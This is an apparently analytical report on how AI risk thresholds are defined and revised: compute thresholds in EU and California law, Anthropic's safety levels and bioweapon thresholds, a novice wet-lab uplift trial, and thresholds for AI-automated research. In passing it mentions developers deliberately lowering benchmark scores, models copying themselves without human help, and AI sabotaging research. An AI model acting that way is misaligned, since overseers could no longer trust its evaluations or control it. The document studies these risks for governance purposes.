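California's law is unusually explicit about what makes a good legal definition. From January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions. It must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will apply to them, whether the test is simple, and whether outsiders can verify that the law applies. It must also align the definitions with any federal ones, as far as the law's purpose allows. Developers would benefit from that alignment even if the federal threshold were no better than California's. But lawmakers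 also cared where the threshold falls, since they require the department to make sure that the definitions reflect the scientific literature and cover models at the frontier.

### What happens to a fixed line

Researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute. Suppose training a model to have a certain capability takes 10^25 operations today. The table shows how many operations it would take in later years if training became three or six times as efficient each year.

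| | Three times a year | Six times a year |
|---|---|---|
| Today | 10^25 | 10^25 |
| After one year | 3.3 × 10^24 | 1.7 × 10^24 |
| After two years | 1.1 × 10^24 | 2.8 × 10^23 |

After two years, the compute requirement has fallen by a factor of 9 or 36, depending on the rate of progress. At the faster rate, a model that once needed just enough compute for the EU to presume systemic risk now needs less than three times the Commission's compute threshold for general-purpose models.

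Erben and colleagues advised the EU to raise the threshold to 10^26 rather than lower it, because 10^25 would capture too many models, including older ones that probably pose no systemic risk. They wanted the threshold to cover only the 10 to 20 most advanced models, about as many as a regulator could examine properly.

Both positions make sense because they serve different purposes, but a single threshold can't serve both for long. A regulator that wants to cover every model that could, say, help an amateur make a weapon has to lower the threshold as training becomes more efficient, while one that wants to cover only the leading models has to raise it as the largest runs grow. Suppose both thresholds start at 10^25, and each year efficiency triples and the largest runs quadruple in size. After two years, the first threshold should be 1.1 × 10^24 and the second 1.6 × 10^26, almost 150 times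 as high.

The AI Act favours the second purpose, since it defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models. The European Commission confirms that it doesn't read the phrase as a fixed level of ability. Two identical models could therefore be classified differently if their developers notified the Commission two years apart. This is reasonable if the aim is to learn about new and poorly understood systems, but harder to defend if the aim is to prevent a particular harm, because a model that can help someone make a weapon can still do so after a better model comes out.

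Heim and Koessler point out that better defences might make a given ability less dangerous, so even a threshold meant to track a fixed level of risk might not have to fall as fast as the table suggests. They also describe a dilemma about small developers. As training gets cheaper, more start-ups and universities can build models with a given ability, and a falling threshold would bring them all under the law, with costs for them and for the regulator. In 2024 they estimated that 10^25 operations would cost $7 million in computing, assuming a rather low rental price. The computation that chips deliver per dollar has been doubling roughly every two years.

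### How compute and capability came apart

The case for compute as a proxy rests on scaling laws. When developers use more compute for pre-training, the first phase in which a language model learns to predict text, the model's prediction errors fall in a regular way. Better prediction tends to go with better performance on other tasks, and more capable models can do more harm. Heim and Koessler accept that all three links are imperfect. If each link had a correlation of 0.8 in a simple linear chain, the correlation between compute and harm would be 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.51.

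Erben and colleagues report that training compute helps predict a model's average performance over many tasks but doesn't reliably predict its performance on individual ones. But lawmakers worry most about particular abilities, such as designing a pathogen or breaking into a power grid.

Much of the recent improvement also comes after pre-training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. In 2024 Heim and Koessler thought regulators could ignore compute used after pre-training because it was usually about 1% of the pre-training total, although it could improve a model as much as 5 to 20 times more pre-training compute would. A model with 6 × 10^24 operations of pre-training and another 1% of fine-tuning would count as 6.06 × 10^24 and stay below the EU's threshold. With a fivefold boost, it might perform like an unimproved model that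 had used 3 × 10^25. Heim and Koessler argued that such improvements also help the largest models, so they were unlikely to change how models rank by much.

Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had probably used less training compute for GPT-5 than for its predecessor, GPT-4.5, although GPT-5 was the more capable model. Epoch attributed this to OpenAI getting better returns from additional post-training on a smaller model. If the estimate is right, a compute threshold set between the two would have put the weaker model in the higher tier.

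According to Erben and colleagues, post-training used about 20% of the training compute for R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. They recommended counting all computation that directly updates a model's parameters, whereas Heim and Koessler had proposed in 2024 to count only pre-training. Erben and colleagues added that their recommendations would probably have been different a year earlier.

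Heim and Koessler had already identified a problem with counting compute from every phase of training. The scaling laws describe pre-training, and no comparable evidence links capability to the total across all phases. An operation spent on rewarding a model for exploits that work may add far more hacking skill than one spent on predicting web pages, but the law counts them equally.

Distillation makes the compute count even less informative. A developer trains a small "student" model to imitate a large "parent", and the student can gain much of the parent's ability with relatively little compute. Suppose the parent took 3 × 10^25 operations to train and the student took 4 × 10^24, plus another 10^24 for the parent to write private training examples. The European rules exclude the parent's training, so the student counts as 5 × 10^24, half the EU's threshold. New York's legislators anticipated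 this, and their 2025 bill also covered models distilled from a frontier model if the distillation cost more than $5 million.

Finally, users can get better results from a finished model by giving it more compute while it works. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of finding a working attack, and its user can easily check whether an attack works. With 20 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.9^20, or 88%. Training compute is the same whether the user makes one attempt or 20. OpenAI's o1 and later reasoning models also spend extra compute on a single answer by working through a problem at length. CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank on regulation, criticises the thresholds as a departure from the technological neutrality of the Act's original design. Thresholds based only on training compute favour developers who increase capability by using more compute after training.

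### Hooker's objection and the case for a first filter

The computer scientist Sara Hooker had raised many of these concerns in 2024. She argued that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, that small new models often outperform much larger old ones, and that fixed thresholds could soon become obsolete. Later evidence largely supports her view of the relationship between compute and risk.

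Heim and Koessler accepted that compute is a "very crude proxy" for risk but thought Hooker had misunderstood what the thresholds were for. They proposed using compute, which is easy to measure, only as a first filter. Developers of models above a threshold would have light duties, such as notifying the government and testing the model, and the test results would determine which costly safeguards the model needs. The EU already uses thresholds this way in other fields. For example, online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union have to assess the systemic risks they pose, although reaching that number doesn't itself make a platform dangerous.

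Regulators can apply a training compute threshold before a model exists, and cloud providers can help verify compute without seeing the developer's trade secrets. The threshold would also be hard to cheat. A developer can deliberately lower a model's benchmark score while keeping its underlying ability, but cutting training compute makes the model worse if the training methods stay the same. This protection is weaker than it was because developers can now shift compute from training to running the model.

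The argument that the threshold is a first filter works best against the complaint that it catches harmless models. The developer of a harmless model above the threshold has to do some tests and paperwork, and in the EU can contest the classification through a rebuttal procedure. Dangerous models below the threshold are a more serious problem, because it gives nobody a reason to examine them. A first filter for danger should therefore err on the low side. The Commission could still designate a dangerous model below the threshold, but it would first have to find out about it, perhaps through an alert from the Act's scientific panel. California's SB 53 has no designation procedure in its definition of a frontier model, so it depends more heavily on its threshold.

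The duties that a threshold triggers also matter. Notifying a regulator is a proportionate response to a signal as crude as training compute. The EU requires considerably more above its threshold, including risk reduction and cybersecurity, though providers can drop these measures if they rebut the presumption. Heim and Koessler thought the EU's approach largely fitted their proposal.

One possible alternative to compute thresholds is a method from the *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, a series of expert reports for the Commission. It uses principal component analysis to reduce scores on many benchmarks to a few measures of capability, then uses those measures to identify models with high-impact capabilities. This would be closer than compute to what the Act defines. But it would have the same problems as capability indexes, and regulators would usually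 have to wait until a model was finished to use it. It would be sensible to use compute before training and test results afterwards, which is roughly what Recital 111 anticipates when it calls for benchmarks to supplement the threshold.

### Translating safety levels into operations

In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from advanced technology, published a chart that assigned compute thresholds to safety levels modelled on Anthropic's, without giving a reason for the numbers. ASL-3 covered systems that substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, and its "hardware trigger" was 10^26 operations. ASL-4 covered systems that could enable AGI, and its trigger was 10^27.

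Participants in the discussions behind *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* said it is generally hard to translate between thresholds for compute, capability and risk. To justify equating ASL-3 with 10^26, someone would have to test many models with known training compute for the ASL-3 abilities, using equally good elicitation for each, and show that the abilities were common above 10^26 and rare below it. In 2023 there were probably no models above 10^26 to test. Developers also seldom publish their training compute, as Erben and colleagues note, so outsiders would struggle to do the study even now.

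The institute may have meant that regulators should treat any model above 10^26 operations as ASL-3 until tests showed otherwise. This precautionary reading needs less evidence, because the threshold would only have to be low enough to miss few models with the relevant abilities. It would also need regular revision. If training became three times as efficient each year, a threshold that was right at 10^26 in late 2023 should have been near 10^25 by late 2025. The EU had already set its own threshold at 10^25 for a different reason.

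## Anthropic's AI Safety Levels and the biological weapons threshold

Anthropic defines its AI Safety Levels by dangerous abilities and safeguards, not by training compute. It took the name from the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle germs. *Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) notes that Anthropic followed those levels only loosely. Biosafety has separate scales for organisms and laboratories, whereas Anthropic's first policy used one scale for both a model's abilities and its safeguards.

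### Risk groups and biosafety levels

A risk group describes an organism. Organisms in Risk Group 1 don't make healthy adults ill, while those in Risk Group 4 cause serious or fatal diseases that doctors usually can't prevent or treat. In the United States, the National Institutes of Health lists organisms by risk group.

A biosafety level describes a laboratory's equipment, building and working practices. A BSL-1 laboratory is an ordinary teaching laboratory with open benches, while staff in some BSL-4 laboratories wear full-body suits with their own air supply. The scientist in charge of a project assesses the planned work and proposes a level, which the institution's safety committee usually reviews.

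A pathogen's risk group number often matches the biosafety level (BSL) at which laboratories handle it, but it doesn't have to. HIV is in Risk Group 3, yet hospital laboratories test blood for it at BSL-2, because testing a sample exposes staff to much less virus than growing the virus in quantity would.

A model's dangerous abilities correspond to the risk group, and the safeguards around the model correspond to the biosafety level. But a biologist can look up an organism on a list that somebody else compiled, largely from records of past infections. Anthropic tests its own models, decides what they can do and chooses the safeguards, and it has no comparable history of AI-assisted attacks to consult. Another difference, which Kasirzadeh points out, is that biosafety levels stop at 4, while Anthropic left the top of its scale open.

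### How the levels came to mean safeguards

In the first version of Anthropic's policy, from September 2023, each level number applied to both models and the safeguards for them. ASL-1 covered narrow systems such as chess programs, and ASL-2 covered the general-purpose models of the time. ASL-3 was for models with certain dangerous abilities, and ASL-4 was for models that posed much higher risks and outperformed the best humans in some areas of concern.

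Anthropic published nine versions of the policy between September 2023 and July 2026. The changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) shows what happened to the levels.

| Version | Date | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | Levels describe models and safeguards |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Levels describe safeguards only, and separate capability thresholds describe models |
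| 2.1 | March 2025 | Anthropic drops a promise to prepare tests for the next level in advance |
| 2.2 | May 2025 | ASL-3 security no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | Anthropic stops defining levels for future models |
| 3.3 | May 2026 | Anthropic rewords its threshold for novel weapons |

In March 2025, Anthropic dropped its promise to have tests for each level ready by the time it built models at the level below. It explained that capability thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". For example, under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025), a model that could significantly help amateurs to obtain weapons needed both ASL-3 protections against misuse and ASL-3 security against theft. A model that could do the work of a junior AI researcher needed only the ASL-3 security. If a model passed only the research threshold,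 its security would be at ASL-3 and its protections against misuse at ASL-2, so it would have no single level. General ability may push a model towards both thresholds, as the correlations between benchmarks suggest, but a model need not reach them at the same time.

The requirements of a level can also change while its number stays the same. In May 2025, the month it first activated ASL-3, Anthropic excluded all sophisticated insiders from the attackers that ASL-3 security had to withstand. Previously it had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic reasoned that the danger from amateurs depended on many people getting unfiltered access, which was more likely to happen through a trick that defeated the filters than through theft by an employee. That is a fair argument, but the change weakened the ASL-3 security requirement.

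Whether a company's safeguards are running is a matter of fact, which an auditor with access to its systems can check without agreeing with the company about anything else. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic disclosed that its filters did not run on its human-feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026. About 50,000 people had access to these platforms and generated some 133 million exchanges. Since October 2024, Anthropic's policy had allowed access controls and monitoring to replace the usual protections when users were "sufficiently trusted". Whether this traffic met the ASL-3 standard therefore depends partly on a judgment about whether 50,000 contractors count as sufficiently trusted.

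Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) no longer specifies safeguards for future levels, because the company had found fixed lists of controls too rigid. Anthropic still uses the old labels for existing protections, and its first risk report, from the same month, has an appendix on "ASL-2 and ASL-3 protection levels". For more capable models, Anthropic now recommends that developers make a strong argument that the risk is low, by whatever means, which allows for safeguards that nobody has invented yet. The company concedes, however, that developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment. Two auditors may well disagree about whether an argument is strong, even if they would agree about whether a laboratory meets a checklist.

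### From fixed tests to a case for safety

Under the 2023 policy, Anthropic had to specify its tests in advance. From October 2024, it instead had to argue that a model was far enough below each threshold. Anthropic explained that tests chosen in advance could miss new risks or trigger warnings too early, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one.

The change made it easier for managers to explain away an inconvenient result than it would be with a fixed test. Anthropic still set thresholds for individual tests, such as the virology tasks, but no single test decided the outcome, so Sonnet 4 could keep the lower level.

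The first policy had also required a safety margin. Tests had to give warning while a model was still a sixfold increase in scale away from a dangerous ability. Anthropic dropped the figure in October 2024 because it thought the science of testing was too immature to predict such a margin. In a review of the policy's first year, it admitted that it hadn't designed its tests in one area to establish the margin. Some tests had also left out basic ways of drawing out a model's abilities, such as letting it reason step by step or choosing the best of several answers. Anthropic thought it was unlikely to have badly underestimated its models, but such gaps weaken an argument that a model lacks a dangerous ability, and the new policy relied more heavily on those arguments.

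Anthropic also demoted one of its original thresholds. In 2023, a model with a basic ability to copy itself and keep running without human help would have needed ASL-3 safeguards. In October 2024, Anthropic made this ability only a checkpoint, at which it would test the model further and speed up its preparation of stronger safeguards. The company described the original trigger as "an attempt to establish some threshold" while it learned more about possible threats. It had since concluded that the ability, at the level originally specified, didn't require ASL-3. The ability was as testable as before, but the required safeguards changed because Anthropic had revised its view of the danger.

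If Anthropic could not make the case that a model was far enough below a threshold, its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) required it to "act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold". This happened with Opus 4.

### The zone of ambiguity

Anthropic had left open a return to ASL-2 if further tests cleared Opus 4. Nine months later, in its announcement of Version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) described a "zone of ambiguity" around biological risks. Its models now passed most of the tests it could run quickly and easily, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing these tests wasn't strong evidence that the risk was high either.

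A driving theory test works in much the same way. It screens out people who probably aren't ready to drive, but someone who passes may never have driven. Once every candidate passes, an examiner needs a road test to learn anything more.

Other developers have the same difficulty. Ho and Berg examined the biological tests of eight AI companies and found that models had quickly come close to the maximum score on all the public benchmarks, the most common type of test. The companies published so little about most of their other tests that outsiders could hardly judge their quality. Trials with people, the closest to real conditions, were rare. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) covers seven developers and lists only one, Anthropic's small trial in which participants wrote plans.

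The ambiguity matters because a developer and a government may need different amounts of evidence to act. Suppose a company clears a model only if it is 95% sure the model is below the threshold, while governments will regulate the whole industry only if they are 90% sure a model is above it. If a model had a 30% chance of being above the threshold, its developer would strengthen its safeguards, but no government would act. Anthropic reports a similar experience. It had hoped that reaching a threshold would help create agreement about the risks, but because it was uncertain itself, it could make only a weak case to other companies and governments.

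Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on Version 3.0 at Anthropic, thinks it was a mistake to imagine a single risk line. Such a line would have to come early enough to prevent companies from imposing serious risks, but late enough for campaigners to have a realistic chance of winning global action. A line early enough for precaution may come long before the evidence can persuade anyone else. Models may still differ greatly in how much they help amateurs, even if no single line meets both requirements.

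### A trial with 153 novices

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI models help novices do laboratory work. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and AI models and 76 to use the internet alone. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked without human guidance on five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence.

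The materials were in Risk Groups 1 and 2, and all participants worked in the same kind of BSL-2 laboratory. The AI models included Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4, and models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, all without the filters that normally block dangerous answers. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each participant was in.

Before the trial, the researchers registered their main measure, the share of people who would complete all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three, as did five of the 76 without it.

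| Measure | With AI | Internet only | Ratio | 95% interval for the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 | 0.24 to 2.62 |
| Typical task, estimated from all five | | | 1.42 | 0.74 to 2.62 |

So few people finished the core tasks that the result could easily have been different. Four more successes in the AI group would have raised its success rate to 10.4%, about 1.6 times the internet group's. Hong and colleagues planned the trial assuming that about 40% of the AI group and 19% of the internet group would finish. At the success rates they observed, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

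The researchers therefore pooled the results of all five tasks, which they had not planned to do. They estimated an uplift of 1.42 times for a typical task, with an interval from a moderate handicap to a substantial benefit. They also divided the tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of these, a larger share of the AI group than of the other group completed the step. The difference was clearest in cell culture, where 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the other group. Among participants who attended nearly every session, the rates were 80% and 63%, a gap that chance alone would be unlikely to produce. AI probably helped a little, but the trial can't show that it helped anyone to finish.

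In Anthropic's trial, average marks for a written plan were 2.53 times as high with Opus 4 as without it. One explanation for the lower figure in the laboratory is that a written plan may be a poor proxy for practical success. But 2.53 is just inside the laboratory result's interval of 0.74 to 2.62, and it is a ratio of average marks, whereas the laboratory figure is a ratio of success rates. Anthropic's threshold of 2.8 is also a ratio of average marks, so it can't be used to classify the laboratory result, even though the whole interval is below it.

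A ratio may also be the wrong measure of "significant" help. METR's *Five lessons from AI biology RCT* (2026) gives a gain of 15 percentage points as an example of a larger effect that a future trial might find. Suppose model A raises the success rate at a dangerous task from 0.1% to 0.5%, and model B raises it from 50% to 65%. Model A multiplies the success rate by 5 and model B by 1.3, but if 1,000 people tried, A would add 4 successes and B would add 150. Model A would be the more dangerous one under a tier based on ratios, and model B under a tier based on differences. The extra successes are closer to what people fear, though their number also depends on how many people try.

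The participants may have got less out of the models than a determined attacker would. Two in five people in the AI group never uploaded a picture for a model to examine, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. But participants who used AI more were not clearly more successful at cell culture, so more use alone might not have helped. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case. They left out acquiring materials and setting up a laboratory, and did not ask participants to combine the tasks into a complete project.

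*Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025) argues that safety assessments put too much weight on tacit knowledge, the practical skill that is hard to put into words. It cites a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build an explosive. The trial partly supports this argument, because more than half of the people with only the internet succeeded at cell culture, which is supposed to be hard to learn without a teacher. But only nine of the 153 participants completed all three core tasks. Some obstacle still stopped most novices, with or without AI, though the obstacle may just have been the eight-week limit.

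Anthropic wrote in February 2026 that it had supported "an extensive wet-lab trial" with ambiguous results, but did not name the trial. The trial by Hong and colleagues is a plausible but unconfirmed match. The Frontier Model Forum, to which Anthropic belongs, helped to fund it, and the researchers thank four Anthropic employees for help with its design and operation. But they also thank staff at five other AI companies, and six days after the paper's date, Karnofsky described the results of a well-resourced randomised trial as forthcoming. He may have written that passage earlier or meant a different trial.

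### Why trials finish after stronger models appear

A company typically has only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and its planned release, according to METR. The laboratory trial took a team of four people more than a year, because they first had to design and pilot the tasks, get ethical approval and recruit participants. During the eight weeks of laboratory work alone, companies launched four new frontier models. By the time the results appeared in February 2026, Anthropic had moved on to Claude Opus 4.6.

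Because of this delay, trials of this kind are better at showing that current models have crossed a threshold than at showing that they have not. If the researchers had found a large uplift, the result would still have been useful, since later models would presumably help at least as much. A finding that mid-2025 models gave little help is much weaker evidence about the models of 2026.

METR proposes running such a trial about every six months and using the results to interpret the quick tests that companies run on each model in between. For example, if models that scored 70% on a quick test gave an uplift of 1.4 times in the laboratory, a company could assume the same uplift for the next model that scores 70%. This would stop working once models reached the maximum score on the quick test. It also relies on a company being able to tighten its safeguards after a worrying result, which it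 can't do for a model that people have already downloaded. The trial cost $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million and $2.9 million for two well-known biology benchmarks. METR considers the main difficulty to be a shortage of people who can run such trials, rather than money.

The trial came late, but Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters' estimates of biological risk fell into a notably narrower range after they saw its results and each other's predictions. The forecasters also thought that a fivefold uplift in a future trial would correspond to a doubled likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. Anthropic's analysis had also placed significant additional risk at fivefold uplift. If the forecasters are right, that number has some meaning outside the test. People would still have to decide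 whether a doubled risk justifies a given safeguard, and the answer might depend on whether the starting risk was one in a hundred or one in a million.

### The threshold for novel weapons

Since March 2025, two months before Anthropic released Opus 4, its policy has had two thresholds for these weapons, which the company now calls CB-1 and CB-2. CB-1 concerns known chemical and biological weapons and people with basic technical training. It resembles the threshold Anthropic applied to Opus 4, but it no longer mentions radiological or nuclear weapons and covers only weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage. CB-2 concerns novel weapons and much more capable groups.

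Anthropic gave three definitions of the higher threshold in fourteen months.

| Date | Who gets the help | What the model has to do | Scale of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | State programmes with moderate resources and expert teams | Substantially improve their ability to develop weapons | None in the short definition |
| February 2026 | For example, teams with moderate resources and expert support | Significantly help them to make and use weapons | Far beyond COVID-19 |
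| May 2026 | Well-resourced teams | Replace scarce, world-leading expertise | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse |

Anthropic said it changed the wording in May 2026 to follow the threat more closely. The latest definition is based on a hypothetical team with millions of dollars and recent PhD graduates from top programmes. A model passes the threshold if such a team could use it to do work that would otherwise require one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists.

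The change from the February threshold to the May one could move a model above or below the threshold. A model that greatly speeds up an expert team's work on a weapon far worse than COVID-19, but leaves the team still needing its specialist, would have been above the February threshold and is below the May one. The reverse is true of a model that can replace the specialist, but only for a weapon about as harmful as COVID-19.

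The new wording is still better than "significantly help" in one respect, because it identifies a point at which the risk might change. If scarce expertise is the main barrier, replacing the specialist would open the work to many teams that have money but can't recruit one. Anthropic also uses a fixed baseline, comparing the team with one that has only the best AI models of 2023. If the baseline moved forward every year, each new model might seem to add little, even if the total help from AI had become very large.

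But the new threshold is harder to test. Researchers would have to recruit teams of experts, who are scarcer than students, and decide what counts as success in work that nobody has done before. They would also need much stricter oversight, since the research itself could be dangerous.

*Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside assessment of Anthropic's conclusions about Claude Mythos 5.1, notes that the company already treats several models, including this one, as able to give amateurs significant help with known weapons, the CB-1 threshold. Anthropic's precautionary rule lets it assign the safeguards without proving the ability, so this treatment doesn't establish that the models have it. Because CB-1 is applied to all these models, it no longer distinguishes between them, and the debate is now about whether a model can replace or meaningfully accelerate experts.

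The reviewers want Anthropic to work with outside groups on new CB-2 tests, run larger trials with people and commission independent risk assessments. As far as they knew, the newest automated test for CB-2 dated from the release of Claude Opus 4.8 on 28 May 2026, two days after the rewording. A rule-out argument for CB-2 can have the same problem as the one for Opus 4 if models master the available tests faster than people write new ones.

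### The measurement critique and the later record

In September 2024, Kasirzadeh analysed Anthropic's first policy as a measurement model, which infers something unobservable from observable evidence. In this analysis, the policy inferred the risk of catastrophe from test results and the conditions under which people would use an AI model. The safety level was an ordinal measurement, which ranks AI models without measuring how far apart they are. A good measurement would be valid and also reliable, meaning that different assessors would consistently assign the same level.

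Kasirzadeh doubted that the policy met either standard. Red-teaming, or trying to provoke dangerous behaviour, depends on the testers' skill and cannot cover every possible use, so a model that passes may still be dangerous. Anthropic's later experience supports this doubt about validity. It also suggests that a model that scores high on tests of dangerous capabilities may be less dangerous than it looks.

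Kasirzadeh also warned that undefined higher levels could turn the standards into a moving target, and wanted experts to explore whether more definite upper limits were possible. Anthropic instead gave up defining future levels. The novel-weapons threshold moved considerably across three versions in little more than a year, although at least some of the movement came from thinking harder about the threat.

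Anthropic's 2023 policy described a catastrophe as an AI model directly causing thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Kasirzadeh asked why the thresholds should be set there rather than at, say, 100,000 deaths, and objected that "directly" excluded harms caused through longer chains of events. The current policy has no such figures and uses "catastrophic risk" in its ordinary sense for the most severe harms. Anthropic therefore doesn't have to defend an arbitrary number, but assessors have a vaguer term to apply.

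Kasirzadeh recommended a larger safety margin for the higher levels, with the burden of proof on the developer. About two weeks after the article appeared, Anthropic dropped its sixfold margin but kept the burden of proof on itself. That burden led it to apply stronger safeguards to Opus 4. Kasirzadeh also worried that several models could be dangerous in combination even if each was safe alone. Anthropic now publishes risk reports that cover all its deployed models together. This makes it possible to consider dangerous combinations but doesn't guarantee that anyone will find them.

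The critique applies less to the levels now that they describe safeguards. Anthropic applied ASL-3 to Opus 4 under uncertainty, and such a decision can be right even if nobody has measured the risk, just as a doctor may sensibly isolate a patient before the test results arrive. The measurement problem now lies in the capability thresholds, where underestimating a dangerous model's capabilities would still leave it without the safeguards it needs.

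Reliability has been tested much less than validity. Anthropic assigns the tiers itself, and its current policy requires outside review of its risk reports only in certain circumstances. These reviewers comment on the evidence and reasoning in Anthropic's own report, so even a favourable review would not show that a second team, assessing the same model from scratch, would have put it in the same tier.

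## The threshold for AI that automates AI research

Outsiders have looked more closely at another of Anthropic's thresholds, the one for AI that speeds up AI research. Models could help build better models, which then help build still better ones, a feedback loop that researchers call recursive self-improvement. Dangerous abilities of every kind could then arrive faster than companies can prepare for them. Anthropic redefined the threshold several times as its models approached it, and in November 2026 it told investors that it had met the latest version.

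### Five definitions in fifteen months

Anthropic introduced a threshold for AI research in October 2024 and split it in two in March 2025. Williams and Freund quote both definitions in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. A model would reach the lower threshold if it could "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Researcher at Anthropic". The higher one required "the ability to cause dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling". Effective scaling combines growth in training compute with improvements in how efficiently developers use it.

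On 10 February 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 was still below the lower threshold, but said that ruling out that a model had reached it was getting harder and took more subjective judgment than the company would like. Two weeks later Anthropic dropped the lower threshold. Its new policy had only one threshold, for a model that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year", which had already been the company's working definition of the higher threshold.

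| Date | What has to happen | Point of comparison |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025, lower threshold | A model can do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher | A junior employee |
| March 2025, higher threshold | A model can dramatically accelerate effective scaling | Progress from 2018 to 2024 |
| February 2026 | A model could fit two years of progress into one | Progress from 2018 to 2024 |
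| April 2026 | AI progress doubles, plausibly in large part because of automation | The rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI |
| July 2026 | As in April, and the trend seems likely to bring even greater acceleration | The rate expected without AI, and also the fastest extended rate observed without it |

The April version also added a second way to meet the threshold. Anthropic's models meet it if they can replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five.

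These changes affected what Anthropic was classifying as well as where it set the threshold. Until February, the definitions described what a model could do. Since April, Anthropic can also meet the threshold through the pace of AI progress, which depends on its staff, its chips and several generations of models. A company could therefore cross the threshold even if no single model did.

### Doubling progress and doubling productivity

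Anthropic reworded the threshold in April because the February version could mean either that AI doubles the rate at which models improve or that it doubles researchers' productivity. The company meant the first. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) gives the example of a normal year in which compute and efficiency each triple, so effective scale grows ninefold. At double the rate of progress, two years of growth happen in one, and effective scale grows 81-fold (9 × 9).

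Doubling overall progress is harder than doubling progress in efficiency alone. Suppose AI doubles progress in efficiency but can't make chips arrive any faster. In a year, efficiency then improves ninefold and compute grows threefold, for a combined 27-fold gain, or a year and a half of normal progress. To reach 81-fold with the same growth in compute, efficiency would have to improve 27-fold, which normally takes three years. AI would therefore have to triple the pace of efficiency progress to double overall progress.

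### The rate of progress without AI

Under the April definition, Anthropic has to compare its actual progress with the progress it would have made without significant help from AI, but nobody can observe that hypothetical progress. The biology trial had a control group that used only the internet, while Anthropic has no comparable group of researchers working without Claude.

The comparison also gave a result that Anthropic didn't want. Suppose a company used to make 1.0 unit of progress a year without AI. Good ideas then become harder to find, so it would now make only 0.5 without AI. AI doubles this to 1.0, but progress is still no faster than before. The table compares this case with two others, all starting from a past rate of 1.0.

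| | Rate without AI | Actual rate | February: double the past rate | April: double the rate without AI | July: double both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI makes up for a slowdown | 0.5 | 1.0 | No | Yes | No |
| AI doubles steady progress | 1.0 | 2.0 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| New staff and chips double progress, and AI adds a little | 2.0 | 2.2 | Unclear | No | No |

The last case is unclear under the February wording because that version was based on what a model could achieve but didn't specify how to separate its contribution from everyone else's. The higher threshold of March 2025 had the same working definition, so it gives the same results. The entry-level threshold might or might not be met in each of the three cases, because it depends on which jobs a model can do, not on how fast research is moving.

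In July, Anthropic decided that the first case should not count, because if other factors kept slowing research as fast as AI sped it up, the trend would probably continue rather than accelerate. The company conceded that the threshold, which is meant to detect the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, "has proven difficult to operationalize".

That answer makes sense if the worry is runaway progress. But the company in the first case depends on AI for half of its progress, which would concern anyone who feared that AI might sabotage the research or that staff might stop understanding it. Anthropic's policy partly covers this case with a separate threshold for AI systems that the company relies on so heavily that sabotage could lead to catastrophe.

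### OpenAI's comparison with 2024

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) compares a model's effect on research with a fixed year, 2024, so OpenAI can at least check its records for the baseline. The framework has two levels for self-improvement. A model reaches "High" if its impact, relative to 2024, is equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant. It reaches "Critical" if it is a superhuman research scientist, or if it causes a generational improvement in a fifth of the time equivalent progress took in 2024 and keeps this up for several months. OpenAI's example is getting from the o1 model to o3 in four weeks, which implies about twenty weeks at the 2024 pace.

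"High" resembles the entry-level threshold that Anthropic dropped, because both compare AI with an employee, but the two could classify the same model differently. An AI that writes excellent code but needs a researcher to direct it every hour might be as useful as a good assistant, and so reach "High", without being able to do a junior researcher's whole job. A model that makes up for the slowdown could also reach "High", since that level depends on how much the model helps researchers. It would not reach "Critical" through faster progress, because the pace would be the same as before.

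If AI tripled a company's rate of progress, the company would be above Anthropic's threshold but below OpenAI's, which is fivefold. OpenAI's "High" tier for self-improvement requires stronger security, while its "Critical" tier requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. Halting development is a heavy burden, which is some reason to set the threshold high. But at five times the old pace, a year's worth of progress takes about ten weeks, which would leave little time to work out the safeguards.

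### What the indicators show

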